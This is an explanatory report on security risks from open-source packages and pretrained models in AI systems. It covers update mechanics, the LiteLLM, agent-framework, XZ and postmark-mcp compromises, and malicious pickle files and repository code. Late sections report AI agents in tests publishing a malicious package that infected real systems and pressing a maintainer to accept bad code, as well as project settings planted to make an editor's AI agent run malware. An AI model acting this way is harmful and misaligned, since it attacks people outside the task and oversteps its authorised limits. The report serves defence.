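# Open-source components and pretrained models as a security risk in AI systems, and how to scrutinise their updates

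## Why AI systems are built on outside code and models

Open-source components and pretrained models are ready-made parts that organisations use to build AI systems. An open-source component is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. A pretrained model is one that somebody else has already trained. The download consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Most of these parts are free, and many change as their publishers issue new versions. Anyone who can alter a part at its source can therefore alter every system that takes in the next version. The organisations running those systems did not write the part and seldom have the staff to inspect it. Models are harder to inspect than code. A reviewer can find the line of a program that does a given thing, but what a model has learned is spread across all of its weights, as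 the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) explains.

### The parts of a company chatbot

A company might want a chatbot to answer employees' questions from its internal documents. When an employee asks how much parental leave she may take, a filter first checks the question for hostile or forbidden content. An embedding model, which is a small model, then converts the question into a list of numbers. It gives passages with similar meanings similar lists. A vector database stores such a list for every passage in the company's documents and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. An agent framework, the library that runs these steps in order and lets the chatbot's language model use tools, combines the question and the passages into one prompt.

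A gateway then routes the prompt. It may send hard questions to a paid provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the rest to a model on the company's own server. On that server, an inference library loads the weights of a base model, adds a fine-tuned adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to the company's vocabulary and tone) and computes the answer. The answer passes through another filter before it reaches the employee.

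| Part | Usual source | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A model hub | Weights, configuration files, a template for formatting chats, sometimes code |
| Fine-tuned adapter | The company's own training, or another user's upload | Extra weights that fit one base model only |
| Embedding model | A model hub | Its own weights, and an index that the company must rebuild if it changes the model |
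| Inference library | A package registry | Numerical packages and compiled code for graphics processors |
| Agent framework | A package registry | Connectors to tools, and often a gateway |
| Gateway | A package registry or a ready-built image | Code for each provider, and access to the company's keys for all of them |
| Vector database | A registry or a hosting company | A server and a package for talking to it |
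| Filters | A registry or a hub | Often further models |

A model hub is a public site for downloading models and their accompanying files, and Hugging Face is the best known. A package registry does the same for code. PyPI serves Python packages and npm serves JavaScript ones, and build tools download from them automatically. Each item in the table is a dependency, meaning outside software that the chatbot needs to run. Most have their own dependencies, which programmers call transitive dependencies. The company's developers might choose eight parts and end up with a hundred or more packages on the server.

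Some teams install LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, because it gives programmers a single interface to many model providers. Others have it only because a framework such as DSPy or CrewAI brought it in, as *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* names nine projects that depend on it directly, most of them tools for building agents. A company that picks one of those frameworks may be running LiteLLM without knowing it.

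It is hard to say how many organisations know what they run. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and GCSCC, 2026), a British study, found that 78% of respondents had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. That is about 14 of 18 people, all of whom were due to attend a workshop on the subject, so the evidence is anecdotal. Their organisations did at least care enough about the problem to send them.

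### Why teams borrow the parts

Few companies that want a chatbot can train a large language model from scratch, but they can download a trained model's weights in an afternoon. The Coalition for Secure AI's guide describes at least three stages of development, usually handled by different teams: initial training, often on petabytes of text (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), further training for particular tasks, and deployment.

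The company could also rent a closed model through a provider's interface instead of downloading one, but many choose open weights because of price. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives list prices per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) of $4.40 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Models differ in how many tokens they use for a job, so the cost per finished task is probably a better guide. On one set of software engineering tasks, the newer GLM-5.3 solved 69% at an average of $3.99 a task, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. On a test of scientific work, however, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 13%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that wants cheap answers to easy questions and good answers to hard ones will use both kinds of model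 through the gateway.

Teams also rely on outside code and models because new releases are so frequent. Interest in an open model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring review of its platform (2026). A team that wrote all its own software around one model would be rewriting it several times a year.

Much of that rewriting would concern the inference library. A weights file holds numbers but not the full procedure for using them, so the library has to supply code that matches the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations for which those numbers were trained. When a laboratory releases a model with a new architecture, existing versions of the library usually cannot run it. Volunteers and companies add support, often within days, and everyone else gets it by updating. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025)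 found that the transformers library, which Hugging Face maintains, is the one most often listed for models on the hub. A team that wants the new model must usually take the new library too, along with any other changes in it and in the packages it depends on.

Teams also use copies of models made by third parties. Many users cannot fit a large model on their hardware, so they look for a compressed copy. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's August report, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published 54 of them. Anyone who downloads Qwen in that format is therefore very likely trusting a third party as well as Alibaba.

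### How many depend on how few

Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to its spring review. The August report gave 2.96 million, which theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* also cites. By the end of November 2026, the number was above 3 million, according to 凤凰网.

Hardly anyone uses most of them. In the August figures that The AI Wire reports, 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The spring review put that last share at only about half, presumably because the two editions used different counting methods. It also found that the 200 most popular models, about one in ten thousand, took 49.6% of downloads. Use in public applications is similarly concentrated. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that, among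 models linked to demonstration apps hosted on Hugging Face, the top tenth held 79.8% of the links.

Less famous models get the most downloads. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded in August, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It does the job the company chatbot needs done in its search step. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that, in a snapshot from July 2026, it made up 9.1% of the downloads of the 3,000 most popular models.

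A billion and a half downloads do not represent that many separate decisions to use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, warns that automated build systems, bots and repeated downloads inflate the totals, especially for small models, while a large firm that copies a model once to its own servers counts as a single download. It still found that download counts correlated strongly with every other available measure of use. The repeated downloads also matter for security, because a machine that fetches a component afresh each time can receive a changed version without anyone checking it.

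Download counts also don't measure dependence between models. A fine-tuned model inherits most of what its base model contained. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a number that grew by 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba's count, reported by Fortune (2026), is above 300,000. The two counts must define derived models differently, but on either one, a flaw in one family of weights could reach a very large number of derived models.

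LiteLLM is the best documented case among code packages. PyPI (2026) put its normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, and Comet gives a somewhat higher figure of 95 million downloads a month. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM in March 2026.

### How an update reaches a server

Developers usually declare a range of acceptable versions for a dependency and rarely name one exact version. A very common range sets only a minimum, such as "version 1.26 or later", usually because version 1.25 lacked some function the program needs. This range has no upper limit. When the installer runs, it fetches the list of published versions from the registry, discards those below 1.26 and those that clash with another package's range, and normally takes the newest one left.

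Suppose that on Monday the chatbot's server gets the newest version of the package, 1.26.4. On Tuesday evening the maintainer, who can change the project and publish its releases, puts out 1.27. On Wednesday a developer at the company corrects a spelling mistake in the chatbot's greeting. The company's build pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish its software, then rebuilds the whole system, downloads every package again and puts 1.27 on the server. The developer approved only the spelling correction. Nobody at the company decided to install 1.27, and perhaps nobody there knows it exists.

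A server that keeps running does not change in this way. The new version arrives with the next fresh install, and fresh installs are frequent. FutureSearch lists developers upgrading their own machines, pipelines rebuilding environments, and cloud workspaces that start from scratch each time.

A lock file prevents unexpected changes in package versions. A tool finds a version of every package, including transitive dependencies, that satisfies all the version ranges, and writes the exact versions to the file. Later installs use those versions and ignore newer releases. Fixing a dependency to one exact version is called pinning. It gives the strongest protection when combined with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a package's contents. If anyone alters the contents, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installer rejects the package. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning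 with hashes for all code dependencies in training.

Pinning only the components a company chose itself leaves those components' own dependencies free to change. A company may fix its agent framework to a single version, but if the framework accepts any later version of its gateway, the next rebuild will still install a newer gateway. LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the project's notice after attackers published harmful versions in its name, listed, among those at risk, people whose projects had pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive, unpinned dependency. Customers running the project's official container image (a ready-built copy of the program and everything it needs) were safe because that image pins its dependencies.

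That episode also gave two rare measurements of how people handle versions. FutureSearch checked the version rules that all 2,337 dependent packages had that day and found that only 283 were protected. The other 88% would have accepted a harmful release, including 1,671 that had not pinned LiteLLM at all. PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40 to 50% of all installs were unpinned and fetched the newest version each time.

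The 88% mostly shows that libraries follow the custom of declaring version ranges and leaving the lock file to the finished application. Libraries declare ranges because two that require different exact versions of a third cannot be installed together, but this means they offer no protection of their own. PyPI's estimate is more worrying because it covers actual installs, and it suggests that nearly half of them had no effective lock file.

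Models have the same problem, though it is less familiar. A program that loads a model from a hub by name gets whatever files are under that name at the time, unless the developer also specifies an exact revision. Those files do change. In a copy of the listing at Hugging Face's *Models*, one of Baidu's popular models had been updated eight minutes earlier. The update may only have corrected the description page, but a user could not tell from the name alone. A company that rents a model has even less control because the provider holds the weights. The company can pin a version only if the provider offers fixed versions, and only for as long as the provider keeps them running.

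### Three risks, and a dilemma

A new version can hurt the company's chatbot in three quite different ways, and the defences against them differ too.

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. Suppose the package that extracts text from PDF files has a flaw that lets a certain kind of malformed file run commands on the server. If an employee adds a supplier's brochure to the document collection and the brochure is such a file, whoever prepared it can take control of the chatbot. The flaw may have been there for years. Once the maintainers publish a fix, anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so the danger to those who have not updated tends to rise on the day the fix comes out.

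A malicious release is a version that someone has deliberately made harmful. In March 2026, for example, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to put password-stealing code into LiteLLM. The harm begins with the update, sometimes during installation, so a company that had pinned the previous, safe version would have been unaffected.

The remaining risk is a change of behaviour that nobody intended as an attack. For example, version 2.0 of NumPy, the package that does the arithmetic in much of Python's scientific software, changed the precision of certain mixed calculations in June 2024. A rule of "1.26 or later" allows this version. The maintainers announced the change and had good reasons for it, but a program that relied on the old results could begin to give slightly different ones. With models the effect can be much larger. A new base model may score higher on every published test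 and yet guess where the old one reported that the documents held no answer, or follow instructions hidden in a retrieved document that the old one ignored. Malware scanners and public lists of vulnerabilities will not reveal such changes, so the company can only notice them by trying the new model on its own questions.

Updating and not updating therefore both carry risk. A team that installs every release on the day it appears gets the repair for its PDF reader within hours, but would have installed the data-stealing LiteLLM release just as quickly. A team that froze all its versions in January avoided that release in March but may still be running the broken PDF reader in June. Sorting releases into good and bad by their descriptions helps little, because a single version can contain a security fix, a changed default and, if someone has taken over the maintainer's account, password-stealing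 code.

Freezing versions also creates more work the longer it lasts. The next model the company wants will need a newer inference library, and that library will need newer versions of the packages it depends on. A team that hasn't updated for eighteen months has to take all of those changes at once, and if an urgent security fix forces the update, the team will have very little time to review any of them.

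## How an update to a trusted package turns malicious

A malicious release reaches the company's chatbot by the same route as a bug fix. The package has its usual name and comes from the usual registry, and the installer follows the version rules the company's developers wrote, but someone else has published the release. Attackers generally start by gaining the power to publish. They then release a version that looks normal, get its code to run on other people's machines, collect the passwords and keys there, and use those to take over another project.

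### The stages of an attack

To upload a new version to PyPI, a maintainer's publishing tool uses a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. PyPI accepts files from anyone with a valid token for the project and does not compare them with the project's public source code, so an attacker with the token can bypass every code review the project has. Maintainers of busy projects rarely publish by hand, so a copy of the token often sits in the build pipeline, where other tools may be able to read it.

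The attacker then copies the latest genuine version, adds some code and raises the last part of the version number, as maintainers do for a small fix. The rest of the package keeps working. In November 2026 somebody published two harmful versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Both still loaded the toolkit's genuine core, so developers who used it saw nothing unusual, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). Reading the source code may not reveal the attack. Researchers at the security firm Endor Labs found malicious code in LiteLLM's March packages that was not in the public GitHub repository where the maintainers keep and review their code, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

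The added code does no harm until it runs. If an attacker hides it in a file that loads when a program uses the package, a server that has the package but never uses it is unaffected. Both LiteLLM attacks of 2026 and the one on agent-framework avoided this limit by using Python's start-up files. A file whose name ends in .pth normally tells Python where else to look for code, but Python also executes certain lines in it every time it starts, for any program. In the March attack, the start-up file took effect the next time Python started after installation, which on a build server may be seconds later, although PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the malware as running on install. Start-up files also make it harder to check for the malware. In October, a developer who started Python or its installer, pip, to look for the bad version set off the malware again, as TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM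 compromesso* (2026) explains.

Once running, the code searches for secrets. Build pipelines commonly keep secrets in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers' machines hold files with saved logins for cloud services, registries and model hubs. The agent-framework malware collected both, and read the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs. It also tried to obtain new access tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to get such tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing only the stored passwords is not enough. StepSecurity, one of the firms that analysed the code, cautioned that there was no confirmation that any service had issued a token.

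A gateway is an especially good place to steal from because it can reach provider keys. The malware in LiteLLM's October release tried to read those keys from the gateway's database, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

Some of the stolen secrets belong to maintainers of other packages, and the attacker can use them to publish malicious versions of those packages too. A group known as TeamPCP did this repeatedly in March 2026. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the group's campaign from the security scanner Trivy on 19 March to npm packages, then KICS (another scanner), LiteLLM on 24 March, and Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, on 27 March. The attackers seem to have published the harmful versions of KICS with credentials from earlier victims (Akamai, 2026), and those of LiteLLM with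 credentials from LiteLLM's own pipeline. Security scanners were useful targets because they usually run in the pipeline, close to the publishing keys.

### LiteLLM in March

Many projects run Trivy automatically before each release to look for known vulnerabilities. Pipelines often fetch it by a tag, a version label that Trivy's maintainers can move to different code. On 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers moved the tags of Trivy's ready-made pipeline step to a malicious release. Pipelines that had used the same tag for months then received the malicious code.

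LiteLLM's pipeline was one of those that ran Trivy without pinning it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives two further causes. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held the keys for publishing to PyPI and the container registries as permanent secrets. Trivy, which LiteLLM ran to find security holes, therefore had access to everything needed to publish LiteLLM.

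At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after, without changing the source code on GitHub. In 1.82.7 the malware was in one of the gateway's files and ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file that ran whenever Python started. This greatly widened the malware's reach but also exposed it, because the file launched another Python process, which ran the file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory.

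The compromised LiteLLM package crashed inside the code editor of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, as The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports. He investigated with Anthropic's Claude, which confirmed the malware in a fresh download inside an isolated container and suggested PyPI's security address, according to Willison (2026). The attackers used a compromised GitHub account to close the public warning and keep the news quiet, and they also made 70 of the company's private repositories public, as Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found. If their start-up file had been less clumsy, the attack might have gone unnoticed for many more hours.

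Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure, reported by lilMONSTER (2026), is 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocks further installs. Integrity360 (2026) gives a timeline of about three hours, with discovery at 11:48 and quarantine at 13:38.

PyPI's figure is the most credible, partly because PyPI imposed the quarantine. If McMahon found the malware at 11:48, a 40-minute window would already have closed, yet he could still download the package afterwards. The download counts also support PyPI's figure. At LiteLLM's normal rate of 1,700 installs a minute, there would be 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, even if all of them fetched the newest version. According to lilMONSTER, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the harmful releases. Some of those may have been downloads of Telnyx, but that package is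 far less popular. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, the normal rate gives about 258,000 installs, and 119,000 is 46% of that, which agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned.

It took months to learn what had been stolen and from whom. Help Net Security reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A link presumably means the archive held credentials or files connected with the company, but it does not prove that anyone broke into the company's systems. G DATA (2026), a German security company, warns that attackers may wait before using stolen credentials. A company that had seen no intrusion by April could therefore not assume it was safe.

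### LiteLLM in October

After the March compromise, LiteLLM replaced its keys, pinned the outside steps in its GitHub pipelines and began to separate testing, security scanning and publishing, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing keys. It released a clean version from the new pipeline on 30 March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that by October releases ran through a private repository, the project signed its container images, and only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish.

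The project also avoided being compromised in an attack in May, when somebody published harmful versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the client library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's service directly and had never installed the library.

On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file still contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents that the company had opened for public preview less than three weeks before. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

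Oliver Jensen and Mateo Wang of LiteLLM describe what followed in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), which The Hacker News quotes and summarises in *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Their post, published on 23 October, replaced the company's earlier explanation that the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability and then taken tokens from log files. Many news reports still give the earlier explanation.

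On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. The platform's agents needed the token to propose code changes. LiteLLM had not restricted the token's permissions, and the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, so the attacker gained the owner's power over every repository. That evening the attacker ran pipeline jobs that sent out the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, then deleted the records a few minutes later.

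Nothing further happened in public for eleven days. On the morning of 21 October the attacker overrode the rules that protect the main code from unreviewed changes. They then altered the release process to take its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. They used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0, which appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and as container images seven minutes later.

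The March repairs addressed the theft of publishing keys from the pipeline. In October the attacker did not need to steal a key, because the owner's token gave control of the pipeline itself. Signatures and trusted publishing, which makes the registry accept uploads only from a named pipeline, did not stop the malware because that pipeline produced it.

Requiring the office-bound account to approve each release, as LiteLLM normally did, might have stopped this one. But earlier the same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish bug fixes more often. The attacker may have watched for such a change or may have been lucky. The old rule might not have stopped the attacker anyway, since someone with an owner's powers had already overridden one set of protections and could perhaps have removed another. Revoking the master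 key in May would have been a much simpler precaution.

Several security firms noticed the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, and Lidor Machluf of Upwind reported it at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, so most of the 1 hour 44 minutes of exposure came after the report. The container images remained available until 14:20. Customers who ran the official image had been safe in March, but in October the tags "latest" and "main-stable" both delivered the malware. Customers of the company's private enterprise registry were not affected.

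The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the cloud security firm Wiz for about 49,000 downloads of the bad version from PyPI. LiteLLM's usual traffic had by then grown to about 23 million downloads a week, so only about a fifth of the installs expected while the bad version was available fetched it, compared with nearly half in March. Perhaps more teams had learned to pin versions, but the two download counts come from different sources and may not be comparable. About four and a half hours later, the attacker had begun testing stolen AWS keys to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense.

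### Microsoft's agent-framework

Four weeks later, on 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still upload and published version 1.26.2 two minutes later. In the new version, the attacker restored a file that the first had altered and gave the start-up file a more ordinary name, which made the change harder to spot. PyPI removed 1.26.2 in about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

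Both versions came from Microsoft's genuine publisher identity on PyPI. Researchers suspect that someone gained access to an account with publishing rights, but the route is unconfirmed. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft told The Register it had made some repositories private while it reviewed them and was taking steps to protect customers. At the end of November, the company still could not say when it would reopen the toolkit's repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. It advised anyone who had installed either version to rebuild the whole environment and replace every credential accessible from it.

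The damage was probably small. TechRadar estimated from the package's average traffic that people might have downloaded the bad versions about 150 times. The two versions were online for a total of 39 minutes, so the same method gives nearer 190, and even that assumes everyone took the newest version. No one has confirmed a victim. A lock file written before 17 November would have kept version 1.26.0 in place, unless a team refreshed it during those 39 minutes. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* is therefore too pessimistic in claiming that lock files would not have protected anyone because the publisher was genuine.

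Microsoft had suffered two similar attacks that year. In May attackers used its Durable Task package on PyPI to spread malware, and in June an attack put a password stealer into 73 of its open-source projects (The Hacker News, 2026). The June attackers added project settings that made a code editor run the malware as soon as a developer opened the folder, and others that instructed the editor's AI agent to run it while setting up the project. StepSecurity found that they used the same contributor's account that was used in May. Nobody has shown that these attacks are connected to the one in November, and according to ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*, the official advisory does not attribute the November attack to any known campaign. But the reuse of an account in June, like the master key at LiteLLM, suggests that organisations often fail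 to cancel all their exposed credentials.

### Winning a maintainer's trust

A more patient attacker can avoid stealing credentials by contributing to a project until its maintainer grants them the right to publish. The best known example is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in almost every Linux system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful fixes. In 2022, other accounts, apparently invented for the purpose, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Over the following months, he gave Jia Tan the right to change the code and publish releases.

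In February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor, hidden behaviour triggered only by a chosen signal. Version 5.6.1 followed in March. The harmful code was disguised as test data, and the script that activated it was in the downloadable release but not in the public repository. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

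Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the new versions had reached test editions of several Linux systems but hardly any of the stable editions that companies run on their servers. If he hadn't investigated the delay, they would probably have reached those too.

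Jia Tan was a real maintainer using his own credentials, so better key management would not have stopped him. (Nobody knows whether he was one person or several.) The project was vulnerable because a volunteer with little time had nobody else to turn to. Much of the code that AI systems depend on comes from projects in a similar position.

### Plug-ins that turn harmful

An attacker who creates a new package needs to win only the users' trust. AI assistants have made this easier because their users install many small plug-ins from authors they have never heard of. A common type is the MCP server, which connects an assistant to an outside service using the Model Context Protocol standard.

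The npm package postmark-mcp was a plug-in of this sort. It let an assistant send email through Postmark, a delivery service that had nothing to do with the plug-in. The plug-in's author published fifteen versions that worked as described. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the author controlled. Koi Security, the firm that discovered the change, counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that 300 organisations were using the plug-in. It assumed that a fifth of downloads led to active use, so the true number could be quite different.

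This release contained no password stealer and no start-up file. An email plug-in has to send email, so a scanner would have difficulty telling an extra recipient from normal use. The assistant's user is also unlikely to notice, because the plug-in adds the recipient after the assistant has written the message. The author deleted the package from npm when Koi contacted him, but copies already installed would keep forwarding email until somebody removed them.

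| Case | Entry route | Time online | Who found it | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing keys exposed through Trivy | 2 h 32 min | Callum McMahon, FutureSearch, after a crash | Stolen data linked to 2,488 corporate domains |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unrevoked master key, then engineers' tokens | 1 h 44 min on PyPI, 2 h 34 min as container images | Security firms, with the report from Lidor Machluf, Upwind | None named; about 49,000 downloads |
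| agent-framework, November 2026 | Unconfirmed; suspected account takeover | 31 min and about 8 min | Security firms, including StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket | None confirmed |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Trust won over more than two years | About five weeks | Andres Freund, after slow logins | None known |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | The author's own package | About a week | Koi Security | None named; Koi estimated 300 organisations using it |

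Attackers who hijacked a package lost control of it within hours, while attackers who were its rightful publishers kept control for a week or more. This is unsurprising, because security firms now scan new uploads to popular packages within minutes, and genuine maintainers can confirm at once that a release is not theirs. With XZ and postmark-mcp, anyone who reported a suspicion to the publisher would have been writing to the attacker. However, the table can only include attacks that somebody noticed, and two of the five were discovered because the attacker's code made a computer crash or run slowly. Attacks that cause no such problems may well have gone unnoticed.

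### AI agents as attackers

In 2026 AI agents carried out parts of such attacks during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. According to G DATA, in one case the model put a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for less than an hour and infected 15 systems. G DATA describes the AI as having acted independently, though it was taking part in a hacking test. Because the test was misconfigured, real people could install the package.

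In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent under test had pressed a real maintainer to accept bad code. This is closer to what happened to Lasse Collin. Neither case shows that criminals are already using agents in this way, and 15 systems is a small number compared with the 49,000 downloads of LiteLLM in October. However, the XZ attacker spent more than two years patiently corresponding with a single volunteer. An agent could write to hundreds of maintainers at once, and the attacker would lose very little if nearly all of them refused.

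## How the files shipped with a model can attack the system that loads them

Downloading a model can put malicious code on the company's server, just as installing a package can, because the download usually contains more than weights. A configuration file specifies architecture settings, such as the number of layers. Tokenizer files define how to split text into tokens. A chat template turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads. Some repositories also include Python code. A GGUF file packs the weights, settings, tokenizer and template together.

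A program that loads or uses the model may carry out instructions that the uploader wrote in three of these parts: the weights file (if it is in an older format), the Python code and the chat template.

### Weights files that run code

Many weights files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which a file of plain numbers would not need. Python follows the instructions in order and keeps the intermediate results on a stack, from which later instructions take what they need. Most instructions only make simple things such as a number or a list, but one kind fetches a function by name from any library on the computer, and another calls that function with values from the stack.

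A legitimate file might use these instructions to call the function that arranges numbers into a block of weights in PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build models. A malicious file can instead call a function that runs operating-system commands and pass it one the attacker chose. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

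*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. PyTorch still adopted pickle as its standard format in 2018, because pickle makes it easy to save complicated objects. Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have collected details of the victim's computer, stolen credentials and opened connections through which an attacker could send further commands.

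The exact share of repositories that still use the format is uncertain. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two figures suggest that most publishers of new models now choose another format, but they don't show a fall from 45% to 9% in a year, because the earlier figure includes models of every age. Old models remain popular, and many repositories keep a pickle copy beside a safer one for compatibility with older programs.

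### Python code in the repository

A laboratory that invents a new architecture can put the Python code for it in the model's repository instead of waiting for the inference library to support it. The transformers library will download and run this code if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so it can read saved logins and send them elsewhere.

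*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) searched five hubs for repositories with custom code, identified by a tag or by certain file names. It found 36,697 among Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, and all 42 repositories on the two small hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, relied on custom code. Nearly two thirds of the Hugging Face models with custom code generate text. The number of new ones peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. For a company that likes to try new language models, the chance of encountering custom code is therefore much higher than 1.74%.

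The same researchers ran automatic code checkers on the files that loading a model could reach. One checker, Bandit, reported a weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there concerned a common programming shortcut that is usually harmless. Another, Semgrep, reported weaknesses in 4.6%, mostly unsafe uses of pickle. These findings are signs of careless programming and don't show that anybody planned an attack.

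Siddiq and colleagues also tried several of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, and these reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. The scanners mainly inspect saved weights, so a clean result on a model's page is weak evidence about its Python code.

Updates make the option riskier. A developer might read a model's code in January, find it harmless and turn the option on. If the program loads the model by name without pinning a revision, it will run whatever code the publisher or someone with the publisher's stolen token adds in June. Nobody has to approve the new code, because the option is still on.

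### How many model files are malicious

Researchers have found few malicious models compared with the number they scanned. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports the results of two earlier searches of Hugging Face. The search with the MalHug detector found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or one in 8,400, and the search with the ModelTracer detector found 14 among 12,793, or one in 900. The samples and methods differed, and neither search could count attacks that its detector missed. The problem may be growing, as Kellas and colleagues cite a study which found that the rate at which people uploaded malicious models rose fivefold in one year.

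The security company Protect AI has a far higher count. Its public database listed 16,977 unsafe models on Hugging Face in January 2026, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). The vendor's own scanner flagged these models, and they include some that no attacker seems to have touched. Of the models listed, the one that other projects mention most often is a tiny test model published by Hugging Face itself, and the one with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an image-recognition model from the company Ultralytics. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 file that three scanners had flagged, and judged it benign because the suspicious function call only retrieved part of the model.

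Hugging Face's own warnings can also be false alarms. Among the popular new models in their survey, Qin and colleagues found 21 files that the hub had labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

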